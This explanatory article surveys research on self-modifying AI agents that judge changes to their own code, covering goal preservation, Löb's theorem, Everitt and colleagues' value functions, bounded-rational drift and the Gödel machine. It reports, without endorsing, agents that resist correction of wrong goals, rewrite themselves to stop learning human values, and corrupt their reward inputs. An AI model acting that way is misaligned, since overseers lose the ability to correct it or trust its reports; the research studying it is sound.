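# How a self-modifying agent can judge changes to its own source code

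## An agent that must approve changes to its own code

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that pursues a goal and can rewrite the code it runs on. The agent, rather than a programmer, decides which changes to make. It judges them with a part of its code called the evaluator, which it can also rewrite. Since about 2001, AI safety researchers have asked how such an agent could judge proposed changes well enough to preserve its goals. They use mathematical logic to study what a program can prove about programs, and decision theory to study how an agent should choose.

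The difficulty is that the evaluator also judges changes to its own code. A bug in a payroll program produces wrong payslips until somebody fixes it, but if an agent accepts a bug into its evaluator, the faulty evaluator judges every later change and may reject the fix.

### A program that holds its own source

It can seem impossible for a program to contain a full copy of itself, since the copy would need to contain a copy, and so on without end. In practice the code sits in a file and the program can read the file. Even without a file there is a way round the regress, as this one-line program in the language Python shows:

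`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The program prints exactly its own text when run. It does this by using one string twice, once as a template and once as the text that fills the gap in the template.

An agent can use a formal system of arithmetic to reason about source code, because any string of characters, including a program's text, can be encoded as a number. "Program number n, given the input 5, prints 10" is then a statement about numbers, which the system can express and sometimes prove. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop, and similar limits hold for almost any question about what programs do. An evaluator that always either approves or rejects a program, and never approves a bad one, must therefore reject some good ones.

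Suppose program A decides to replace one line of its code, turning itself into program B. It could get the same effect by copying B onto a second machine, starting it there and switching itself off. Either way, A chooses which program will hold its resources and act from then on, so researchers treat self-modification as building a successor and handing control to it. A single theory then covers a small patch, a complete rewrite and the construction of a separate agent to replace the first. If the agent leaves its code alone, its successor is an exact copy, and the agent still needs some reason to trust it.

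This treatment leaves out builders that keep running beside their successors. Such a builder can watch its successor and step in, which an overwritten agent cannot do. The treatment also leaves out changes that no evaluator reviews, such as when a stray particle flips a bit in memory and alters the program.

### Utility, theories and proofs

Decision theory supplies the usual standard for choosing among successors. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent tries to maximize expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose an agent delivers parcels, with a utility of 10 for a parcel on time, 4 for a late one and 0 for a lost one. Under its present code, 70% arrive on time and 30% late, for an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A proposed rewrite finds faster routes but loses some parcels, with 90% on time and 10% lost. Its expected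 utility is 9.0, so the agent adopts it. Saying that such an agent "wants" something means only that its code ranks outcomes in this way and acts on the ranking.

The evaluator has to estimate the percentages used in that calculation, but for some properties of a rewrite it can look for a proof instead. Researchers disagree about how far proof should be the standard. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. If n′ means the number after n, then 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0′′. Two axioms of arithmetic are n + 0 = n and n + m′ = (n + m)′. From them, we get 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2.

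A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 to arithmetic would make it unsound, and someone would soon notice because the theory would contradict itself. Unsoundness is harder to detect when the theory remains consistent. This would happen if the added axiom were "the original axioms of arithmetic lead to a contradiction". If the original axioms are consistent, this new axiom is false, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the enlarged theory is still consistent. An evaluator that reasoned in it would never meet a contradiction and could still approve a successor based on a false statement.

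Proofs are texts too, so a theory can express statements about its own proofs. Logicians do this with a provability predicate, written □, where □φ is the arithmetical statement that φ has a proof in the theory. For example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because 1 + 1 = 2 has a proof. φ and □φ are different claims, and an evaluator infers φ from □φ whenever it accepts a successor's conclusions without checking its proofs. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, severely limits when a theory can justify that inference for its own proofs.

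A correct proof in a sound theory can still approve a faulty rewrite if it doesn't account for the limits of the machine that runs the code. For example, a program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and a proposed replacement might compute n(n + 1)/2 directly. A proof by induction establishes that the two agree for every n, which no finite number of tests could do. But the proof is about ordinary arithmetic, where numbers can be arbitrarily large, and a machine that stores whole numbers in 32 bits can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295. When n = 65,536, the correct sum is 2,147,516,416, which fits, but the intermediate product n(n + 1) doesn't. The product wraps around past zero, and the new code returns 32,768.

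### The small target

How much such an error matters depends on whether goals close to the intended one would also be acceptable. The "small target" claim is that only a small share of possible goal systems would be acceptable to humans, so a small error can produce an unacceptable one. The claim is part of the discussion of Friendly AI, meaning AI that benefits humans and does not harm them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), set out the main argument for this claim.

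Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work into three parts: maintaining a well-specified abstract invariant (something that stays the same through every change) in a goal system that modifies itself, choosing something nice to do with the AI, and designing an invariant that does not wipe out the human species. He wrote that wiping out humanity would be much easier, and listed several ways to do it. One was to build a system that modifies itself probabilistically and "does not maintain an invariant optimization target", such as one produced by directed evolution, which breeds variants of a program and keeps those that score well. The scoring selects only for behaviour in the tests, and nothing else keeps the goal the same from one generation to the next. If most of the goals near an acceptable one are bad, many more changes would make an acceptable goal bad than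 would make it acceptable again.

Yudkowsky thought the region was small because human values contain so much. He pictured them as a sum of components, U1(x), U2(x) and so on up to U245(x), though he granted that human psychology does not really run on utility functions. If a designer transfers only ten components, even perfectly, the AI will disregard the other 235 and might, for instance, protect people from harm at the cost of their liberty. Training can also produce the wrong utility function. An AI that learns to make humans smile may end up with one that is best satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

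*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes the task as reaching into an "enormous design space of possible minds" to select one that prefers to be Friendly. It also argues against freezing values, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to re-establish slavery. But it claims that most random changes to values would be worse than no change.

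These arguments rely on examples. Neither text defines a measure over goal systems, so "a small share" has no exact meaning. Engineers also aim for particular goals rather than drawing them at random from the space of possible minds, and how close they come depends on their methods. The claim is therefore best treated as a conditional. If nearly every small departure from an acceptable goal is unacceptable, then an agent that preserves its goals only approximately is not safe. Someone who thinks the acceptable goals form a broad region can see far less danger in the same agent making the same modifications.

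Yudkowsky noticed early that a self-modifying agent with a constant utility function would let nobody change that function, not even programmers who had got it wrong. As his invariant, he therefore wanted a utility function that people could correct and that would stay correctable through self-modification, rather than a list of values. In the 2004 proposal, the programmers write an initial procedure good enough to work out what procedure humanity would prefer, and the initial procedure may then replace itself entirely.

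### The arithmetic of repeated change

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an AI might have to make a million code changes in a row, none of them catastrophic. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky had asked for techniques whose guarantee would hold through a billion changes. Neither figure comes with a derivation, and both are best read as orders of magnitude.

If each modification independently has the same chance p of ruining the agent's goals, the probability that the goals survive N modifications is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. With a billion modifications and a 1 in a billion chance of failure each, pN is 1 and the probability of survival is e^(−1), about 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, pN must be about 0.01, so the chance of failure per modification must be about 1 in 100 billion.

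| Chance of failure per modification | Survival after a million modifications | Survival after a billion modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 37% | less than 1 in 10^434 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99.999% | 99% |

The assumption that the evaluator's errors are independent is doubtful, because the same evaluator, or a descendant of it, approves every change, so its mistakes share causes. An evaluator that reasons about ideal numbers, for example, will repeat the overflow error whenever a rewrite makes it possible. But shared causes can also keep the risk from growing with each change. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the evaluator's method contains a flaw that will sooner or later let a ruinous change through. If it has no such flaw, it never will. The agent then has at least a 99% chance of surviving a billion modifications, or a trillion, because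 it takes the 1% risk only once. Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee of this kind, which would pass intact from each version to the next so that separate risks never accumulate. In 2010 he and his colleagues gave a reason to hope for one. Code runs on a chip that is almost perfectly deterministic, so designers may be able to guarantee what an agent is trying to do, including how it rewrites itself, even where they cannot guarantee the results of its actions.

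The chance p need not stay constant either. If the first modification carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each one improves the evaluator enough to halve the risk of the next, the total risk stays below 0.2% however long the series runs. But p could also rise, because a slightly damaged evaluator might approve more harmful changes.

The formula treats every failure as permanent. If engineers catch and reverse 99 of every 100 bad changes, the effective risk falls a hundredfold, provided that the altered agent lets them. The computer scientist Omohundro (2008) explained that an agent has reason to avoid such a change because, if it alters its goals in the wrong way, it will act against its present goals for its entire future. The formula also treats every failure as total, though a change may shift the goals only slightly. A billion equal steps in random directions leave the goals about 31,600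 steps (the square root of a billion) from where they began, compared with a billion steps if they all go in the same direction. Whether either distance takes the goals outside the target depends on the size of a step and the width of the target, and there is no agreed way to measure them.

### From *Creating Friendly AI* to lists of open problems

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the Singularity Institute launched on 15 June 2001, was the first long treatment of the subject. Yudkowsky ruled out any safeguard that relies on an AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail as the AI improved. Part of the work covers the goal systems of "seed AI", an AI meant to improve itself. He also wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would redesign itself if a later researcher found a better philosophy of Friendliness than its programmers had. Yudkowsky thus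 already wanted an AI's goals to be both stable and correctable.

Maintaining an invariant proved harder than Yudkowsky expected in 2004, when he called it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint" and thought the hard part was choosing the invariant. He came to seek a "reflective decision theory", a theory of choice that also covers an agent's decisions about how it decides. According to Edge's page *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, its purpose is to be a foundation for agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". By 2010 there were partial models to build on. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed that year to decision theories meant to be stable under self-modification and to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is beneficial.

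By 2011, writers close to the institute listed the missing theory as one of the field's open problems. They asked how an agent considering a radical change to its decision mechanism can ensure that its expected utility will not fall, and Yudkowsky argued that Löb's theorem posed a problem for existing decision theories here. In 2013 he began publishing such problems as a numbered series. The *Tiling Agents* topic page on LessWrong, the discussion forum where he posted, lists "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI" as number 2. That October, he said his next step was to describe a batch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013).

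A property tiles if an agent with that property has no motive to build successors without it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines the conditions under which agents' properties tile, and notes that the earlier proof-based approach ran into serious obstacles because of Löb's theorem.

### Three separate questions

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's research agenda (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), distinguishes three challenges: making an agent reliably pursue the goals it has, specifying good goals, and making the agent cooperate while its programmers correct their mistakes. For an agent that rewrites itself, reliable pursuit requires both the ability and the motive to preserve its goals. Any proposed design therefore raises the questions of whether the goals were right at the start, whether the agent can verify that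 a change preserves them, and whether it wants to preserve them, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another.

If an agent starts with the wrong goals, a better evaluator won't correct them and will only make them last longer. Yudkowsky's 2004 recipes for extinction included an agent that improves itself by deduction and preserves, with near certainty, an invariant that does not do what its programmer thinks it does.

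An agent with the right goals and every reason to keep them may still be unable to check a given rewrite of its code. It can then forgo the improvement or accept it on weaker grounds. The order in which it gains abilities also matters. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a default case in which an AI first improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Once it becomes clever enough for guaranteed self-improvement, its values are frozen, including any changes from the earlier drift that this skill could have prevented.

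An agent's reason to care what a check finds has to come from how it scores its options, not from its ability to check. Suppose a rewrite would make the parcel agent count a parcel as delivered once somebody has scanned it. The present utility function gives no credit for scanning, so an agent that scores the rewrite with that function will reject it. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. They concluded that most utility functions should be stable in this way, "provided that the AI can correctly project the result of its own self-modifications". The conclusion also depends on the agent using its present function to score rewrites. An agent that rated each rewrite by the utility the rewritten agent would report would adopt the scanning rule.

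## When an agent wants to keep its goals

An agent with full access to its source code can replace its utility function, but it needs a reason to do so. Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated this in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* with an earlier version of the Gandhi example, in which Yudkowsky himself would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder. Omohundro (2008) argued more generally in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency.

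The argument has four premises:

1. The agent scores each option, including each change to its code, by expected utility under its present utility function.
2. Its later actions will depend on the utility function it has later.
3. An agent that pursues a different utility function will bring about less of what the present one values.
4. The agent can foresee these effects.

If all four hold, replacing the function has a lower expected utility than keeping it, so the agent keeps it.

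### Testing the premises

Whether an agent scores changes with its current utility function depends on its design. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to converge on utility maximization, and his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) illustrates why with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The agent will drive in circles, and a rival can exploit it. If the agent can inspect its own design, it has an incentive to remove the flaw. But this only gives it a reason to have consistent preferences, and an agent can avoid going in circles whether it scores future outcomes with its current or future utility function.

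An agent can change its utility function without changing its later actions, for example by doubling every number in it. Omohundro also noted that an agent short of storage might delete parts of its function that it never expects to use. This preserves its goals only if it is right about which parts it will need.

Most of the exceptions arise because a different function does not always bring about less of what the present one values, though it usually does. Omohundro (2013) points out in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a chess robot will play less chess if somebody reprograms it to play checkers as well. But suppose its owner will scrap it unless it accepts the checkers goal, and it would still play 500 games of chess if it accepted. The chess-only function scores acceptance at 500 and refusal at 0, so the robot accepts. In Omohundro's similar examples, a system that has become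 very poor might take payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

An agent may also deter an attack by adding a desire to retaliate to its utility function and showing the new function to its rivals. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. An agent that follows updateless decision theory, which picks the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, might make the same threat credible without changing its goals. Omohundro also gives an example of a utility function that refers to itself. It measures how long the function stored in the agent has the value zero, so the agent maximizes it by overwriting the stored function with zero.

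In all these cases the agent still uses its present function to choose. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that an agent changes its goals only when the change serves the goals it already has, not that its goals never change. This is just as true of bad goals. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that even AIs clever enough to understand exactly what their creators wanted would not repair their flawed goals, because they would use their current preferences to guide their future ones.

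The remaining premise is that the agent foresees what a change will do to its goals, which is why Yudkowsky uses the word "knowingly". A person who opposes murder will still swallow a pill that makes him want to kill if he thinks it is an aspirin.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each time step in their model, the agent acts and also picks the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that maps the whole history of actions and percepts (what the agent receives from its environment) to the next action. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, and then follows a policy that is optimal for that function. The agent can leave itself unchanged by picking the policy or utility function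 it already has. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a learning program follows one fixed rule for turning experience into action even as its behaviour changes.

The utility function u gives each step a number from 0 to 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The current step has weight 1, the next has weight γ, the one after that γ², and so on, so the most an agent can obtain is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The agent also has a belief, which gives every possible percept a positive probability. Everitt and colleagues assumed that neither the belief nor the utility function responds to self-modifications as such.

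They compared three value functions, which are formulas for scoring an action a after a history h. In the table below, h′ is the history after the action and the next percept, and E is the average over percepts. V is the value of everything that follows h′, which the agent calculates by the same method. The present policy is π, and π_next is the policy that the action installs. The last two columns apply the formulas to an agent that values paperclips. It can keep its goal and make 10 paperclips, or adopt a goal that scores every outcome 100 and make none. (Dividing by 100 would bring these numbers into the range from 0 to 1. The example counts only what happens after the choice and ignores discounting.)

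| Value function | Score of action a | Keep the paperclip goal | Adopt the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u_next(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | 10 | 100 |
| Ignorant | E[u_now(h′) + γV^π(h′)] | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | E[u_now(h′) + γV^π_next(h′)] | 10 | 0 |

A hedonistic agent scores each future by the utility function it will have in that future. It adopts the new goal because 100 is more than 10, and then makes no paperclips. Everitt and colleagues proved that installing a function that gives 1 to everything is optimal for such an agent, because each step then scores 1 and the total reaches the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). The result also holds if the agent correctly foresees how its behaviour will change. After the change, the agent may care only about surviving to collect its scores, and it could be hard to stop.

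An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it forecasts that future as if its present policy would keep choosing its actions, even if it installs a different one. It therefore expects 10 paperclips whether or not it modifies itself. It provably assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in the modification they make. Because it is indifferent between modifications, it may change its goal or wreck its own circuits by accident. Everitt and colleagues warned that designers who picture an agent as separate from its environment typically build this kind.

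Indifference also exposes a gap in an earlier theorem. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only for a strict increase in value. Everitt and colleagues observed that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents too. If such an agent valued keeping and changing its paperclip goal at 10 each, it would keep the goal only because Hibbard's assumption rules out changes that bring no gain.

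A realistic agent forecasts what a new policy will do and judges the result by its present utility function. It therefore scores the new goal at 0 and keeps the old one. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a policy that would do worse than the original after some percept. That percept has a positive probability, so installing the policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original, and an optimal agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent may install a policy that ties with the original, but that policy is equally good by the original utility function.

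In the paper's example, a chess agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent submits the command, but the realistic agent foresees that it would then play worse chess, so it leaves its utility function unchanged.

The paper acknowledges that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, since realistic value is defined as expected utility under the original utility function. The theorem adds that optimality passes from each policy to the next, but only along the path the agent actually takes. An installed policy might still act badly in situations that should never arise. The result also means that designers need not make the agent dislike changing itself. Such a dislike would block harmless changes, such as faster code, and Omohundro doubted that it would work, because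 an agent averse to editing its own source could build a proxy agent to do the modified computations for it.

A realistic agent also protects features its designers wanted it to lose or to use only temporarily. As Yudkowsky noticed, it resists correction if they specified its utility function wrongly. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it try unfamiliar actions at random, because this exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run, even when the agent needs it to discover that its picture of the world is wrong.

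### Agents that choose slightly badly

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model without that assumption. It defines an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice has an expected value at most ε below the best available.

But the agent measures ε from where it stands, and from there the distant future hardly counts. A loss of δ at step t lowers the value at step 1 by only γ^(t−1)δ. If that must not exceed ε, then δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). Since an agent can't lose more than everything, Tětek and colleagues obtained this bound on the expected loss at step t:

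min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

They also constructed an agent that comes within a factor of γ of the bound. It has one action worth 1 and another worth 0, and each version of it installs the next. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the versions take the good action for 66 steps and the worthless one from step 67 onwards. At step 1 this plan loses just under 0.01 out of a possible 10, which is within the permitted error, but at step 67 it loses all 10. With heavier discounting the switch can come sooner, at step 9 when γ = 0.5.

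The bound holds only on average over what the agent might observe. With γ = 0.9 again, a successor could fail completely after an observation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, because the expected loss is at most 0.001 × 10 = 0.01.

Tětek and colleagues contrasted this with agents that optimize perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. For these the bound on the loss does not grow with time:

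| Imperfection | Bound on the value lost at step t | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε below the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.10 at step 23, 10 from step 67 |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step |

An agent that discounts the future too steeply behaves like the last two. All three kinds of agent choose perfectly by their own slightly mistaken standard, so they never install a successor that looks worse to them, and the mistake stays the same size. That mistake may not be small, though, because the figure of 0.2 assumes that the utility function is nearly right in every situation. If a designer leaves out 235 of 245 human values, as in Yudkowsky's illustration, the function could be wrong by half its range or more in some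 situations. At ε = 0.5, the bound is already 10, the maximum possible loss.

The contrast between agents that can and cannot modify themselves also depends on how the model treats those that cannot. A fixed program could work for 66 steps and then stop, with the same loss. Tětek and colleagues exclude such a program by assuming that an unmodified ε-optimizer stays within ε of the best in every situation it reaches. Once an agent can replace its policy, a bound on the original policy's errors no longer constrains the policy that chooses at step 67.

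How worrying the result is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care less about the distant future, they lose no more than ε by their own standards. If they added discounting only to make the calculations manageable, the agent may sacrifice later outcomes they care about. The bound describes the worst case, not what a typical agent would do, and the model has no human operators who could intervene. Knowing about its own errors might not help the agent, because it could make the same error when reasoning about them.

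Setting ε to 0 gives the earlier theorem on realistic agents, with a much shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues found that the theorem holds "almost surely" (with probability 1), whereas Everitt and colleagues had claimed it for every sequence of percepts. The correction matters only if some percepts can have probability zero. Both papers define beliefs so that none do, which makes the two claims equivalent when the set of percepts is finite.

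### Corrupted inputs and learned values

A realistic agent can keep its utility function and still corrupt the function's inputs. If the paperclip agent's function counts paperclips in a camera image, the agent can hold a photograph of a full warehouse in front of the lens. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues does not rule this out, as they pointed out about a chess agent that alters the chessboard program to report wins. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already shown in 2011 that agents which learn from a reward signal, and some other kinds, will choose to delude themselves about their rewards if they can, as *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) summarizes their result. Omohundro's remedy was to define utility by what happens in the world. A robot that maximizes the number of wins recorded in its register can increase that number directly, but doing so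 would not help a robot that maximizes the games it actually wins.

Orseau and Ring also built models in which an action can replace the program that chooses the next action, and they discussed a value function equivalent to the realistic one. In a 2012 model, they let the environment change the agent. Such a change may never pass through the agent's evaluator, so the agent can protect its goals only by acting beforehand to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues left out changes made by the environment.

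Hibbard's self-modeling agents avoid a different difficulty. To score a rewrite realistically, an agent must work out what its successor would do, but a small machine can't run the calculations of the larger machine it might become, at least not before the environment has changed. Hibbard's agent instead learns from its own record. For each past step, it adds up the discounted utility it has obtained since then and rescales the sum to estimate what an endless run would give. With γ = 0.5 and utilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 over three steps, the sum is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.625. Dividing by 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875 gives an estimate of 0.71, out of a possible 2.

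The agent stores these values beside its observations, as if it had observed them too. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, where each extra bit of length halves a program's prior probability. This program models both the environment and the agent. For each possible next action, the agent uses the program to predict the probability P(r) of every value r that might follow, then computes the average, Σ r × P(r). It picks the action with the highest average. Because it looks only one action ahead, it needs no assumption about what form it will have later.

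Hibbard uses chess programs as an example. Their playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough to predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it. The method suits increases in computing power because an agent can make them in small steps and record the results. A change of goals may have no precedent in the record, and the model would then have to extrapolate from other kinds of change.

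Hibbard wanted the agent to estimate human values with its model and derive its utility from them. If the agent scores each action by the values people hold as events unfold, it gains by making people easier to please. Hibbard considered having each decision use the values of a fixed date, which the agent's program would move forward over time. But an agent that maximizes utility by one date's values may rewrite itself to stop the date from changing. As with the agent that stops learning human values, goal preservation would then work against the designer. In Hibbard's final design, the agent scores an action by the values people held just before it, and gives 0 to any past action that led people to rate the same events more highly than they would have before. Those zeros discourage similar actions in future only if the model generalizes well, a question Hibbard expected to settle with statistical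 confidence rather than proof.

### A good motive and a wrong forecast

Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent knows what its modifications will do, and they said that relaxing this assumption was an important next step. Suppose the paperclip agent is offered a rewrite that would let it make 12 paperclips instead of 10, but that has a probability q of destroying the paperclip goal, in which case the agent makes none. The realistic score is 12(1 − q), so the agent should accept only if q is below 1/6. If q is really 0.5 but the agent estimates it at 0.01, the agent calculates a score of 11.88 and accepts, although the correct score is 6. The agent has then taken an even chance of losing its goal, even though it judged the rewrite only by how many paperclips it would make.

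The constant bound for agents with slightly wrong probabilities does not apply here. That model allows the agent to be wrong about what it will observe, but assumes that it always knows exactly which policy it is installing and that no modification affects its beliefs.

If the agent refused every change it couldn't evaluate, it would stay at 10 paperclips. *Preference stability*, a page on LessWrong, describes an agent in this position, which would want an improvement that preserved its preferences but finds none among the options it understands. To improve at all, the agent needs better estimates of q. One way to get them is to rewrite the code that makes the estimates, but the agent has to judge that rewrite with the old code.

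## Changing the part that judges changes

The agent uses an evaluator, E, to judge proposed changes to its code. If a change affects only other code, such as the parcel agent's route planner, E can judge it and stay the same. But E is also part of the agent, so a proposal may replace E with a different evaluator, E′, and something has to judge that proposal.

If the agent's evaluator, E, judges changes to its own code, a flaw in E can make it reject the repair. Suppose E should reject any evaluator longer than 10,000 lines, but a typing error has set the limit at 1,000. The repaired version differs by only one digit, but E rejects it because it has 1,200 lines. A second evaluator could judge the change instead, but it is code too, so the agent would need a way to judge changes to it. Designers can keep adding evaluators, forbid all changes to E, or let E judge changes to itself.

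### A stack of evaluators

Suppose evaluator E1 judges changes to the agent's ordinary code, E2 judges changes to E1, E3 judges changes to E2, and so on. A machine has finite storage, so a stack of different programs must end somewhere. The top evaluator then either can't be changed, judges changes to itself, or can be changed without review. The extra levels may still be useful because the top one can be short and simple, but they don't settle how to handle changes to the top evaluator.

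An endless stack fits in finite storage only if a finite text describes all of it. This is possible if, for example, every level runs the same program. But then E2 gives the same verdict on any proposal as E1 would, so one program that judges changes to itself does everything the stack does.

A close parallel in programming languages is the "reflective tower", a stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs). Each interpreter runs the one below it, so code can redefine the level above it. Muehlhauser (2013) discussed this construction with Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. A real tower needs a top interpreter whose internal state no code can reach. Steunebrink also objected to the ideal of an infinite tower, because if there is always another level of internal state, the meaning of the machine's instructions is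 either circular or has no foundation.

His own system uses one interpreter and a stack of saved states. It moves up a level by taking a saved state off the stack and running it, and moves down by saving the current state. This shows that one program can do the work of many levels. It is no evidence that an evaluator can safely judge itself, because interpreters run code rather than judge it.

### How the Gödel machine works

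*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the fullest account of an evaluator that judges changes to itself. The machine runs a program, p, which initially contains a solver and a proof searcher. The solver can be any program that acts in the environment, such as an ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a "switch program" that would rewrite p and a proof that running it gives higher utility than leaving p alone. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the switch program, which may rewrite anything in p, including the proof searcher.

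The machine runs for T clock cycles. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present cycle t to the end:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the machine's state (everything in its storage), Env is the environment's state, and r(t) is the reward received at cycle t. A designer can substitute another function, such as one that measures the worst case. Computing time counts automatically, since a machine that uses cycles to search has fewer left to earn reward.

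The proofs start from axioms stored in p(1):

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's state | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | Which inputs count as reward, and what actions cost | An input of 11 adds 3 to the total |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment follows one of a given set of probability distributions |
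| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and operations on text | The rules for calculating expected values |
| Initial state | The contents of storage at the start, including p(1) | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The machine can hold a description of its own program for the same reason that a one-line Python program can print itself.

The proof searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which build proofs using a few permitted instructions. A technique can add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or delete a line to free storage, but it can't insert an invalid step. It can also read part of the machine's storage and add the contents to the proof as a theorem with a time stamp. Reading changes some of that storage, such as the pointer to the next instruction, so a technique can't record anything that might change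 during the reading.

Each technique w has a prior probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique with P(w) ≥ 2^(−i) for up to 2^i × P(w) steps. A technique with probability 1/1,024 gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. The search is slower than running the successful technique alone by a constant factor of roughly 1/P(w).

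That constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, a technique of 20 instructions has probability 64^(−20), or about 1 in 10^36. At a billion steps per second, the search would need more than 10^19 years to reach it. The machine could therefore benefit greatly from a better proof searcher.

The statement that the searcher has to prove is the target theorem:

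u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of storage. If it is 1 at cycle t₁, the machine runs the switch program; otherwise p and the searcher keep running. Because checking takes time, t₁ lies slightly in the future. An instruction called check tests whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem. If it is, and enough time remains before t₁, check sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to the switch program.

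### One rewrite, step by step

In Schmidhuber's example, the best strategy is to press a lever forever, while the solver is busy with a long preparation that earns nothing. Suppose the machine runs for 1 billion cycles and the preparation takes up the first 900 million. Each press takes 10 cycles and earns 1 unit, and nothing else earns anything. The solver and the searcher share one processor.

1. A proof technique writes a switch program that would overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher, with a loop that presses the lever. Installing the loop takes 1,000 cycles.
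2. The technique sets t₁ at cycle 20,000,000, which leaves 980,000,000 cycles. From the axioms, it derives that switching earns (980,000,000 − 1,000)/10 = 97,999,900 units.
3. It derives an upper limit for waiting. Nothing will press the lever until the preparation ends or another switch program takes over, and another proof and check would need at least 5,000 cycles. Even if the machine pressed without a pause from then on, it would earn at most (980,000,000 − 5,000)/10 = 97,999,500 units.
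4. Since 97,999,900 is more than 97,999,500, the last line of the proof is a target theorem. The check succeeds and sets the switchbit to 1.
5. After cycle 20,000,000 the switch program runs, and the loop replaces p.

The limit in step 3 covers every rewrite the searcher might have found later, without listing any of them. The evaluator has also approved its own deletion. Schmidhuber expected this outcome in what he called uninteresting environments, where "reward is maximized by becoming dumb".

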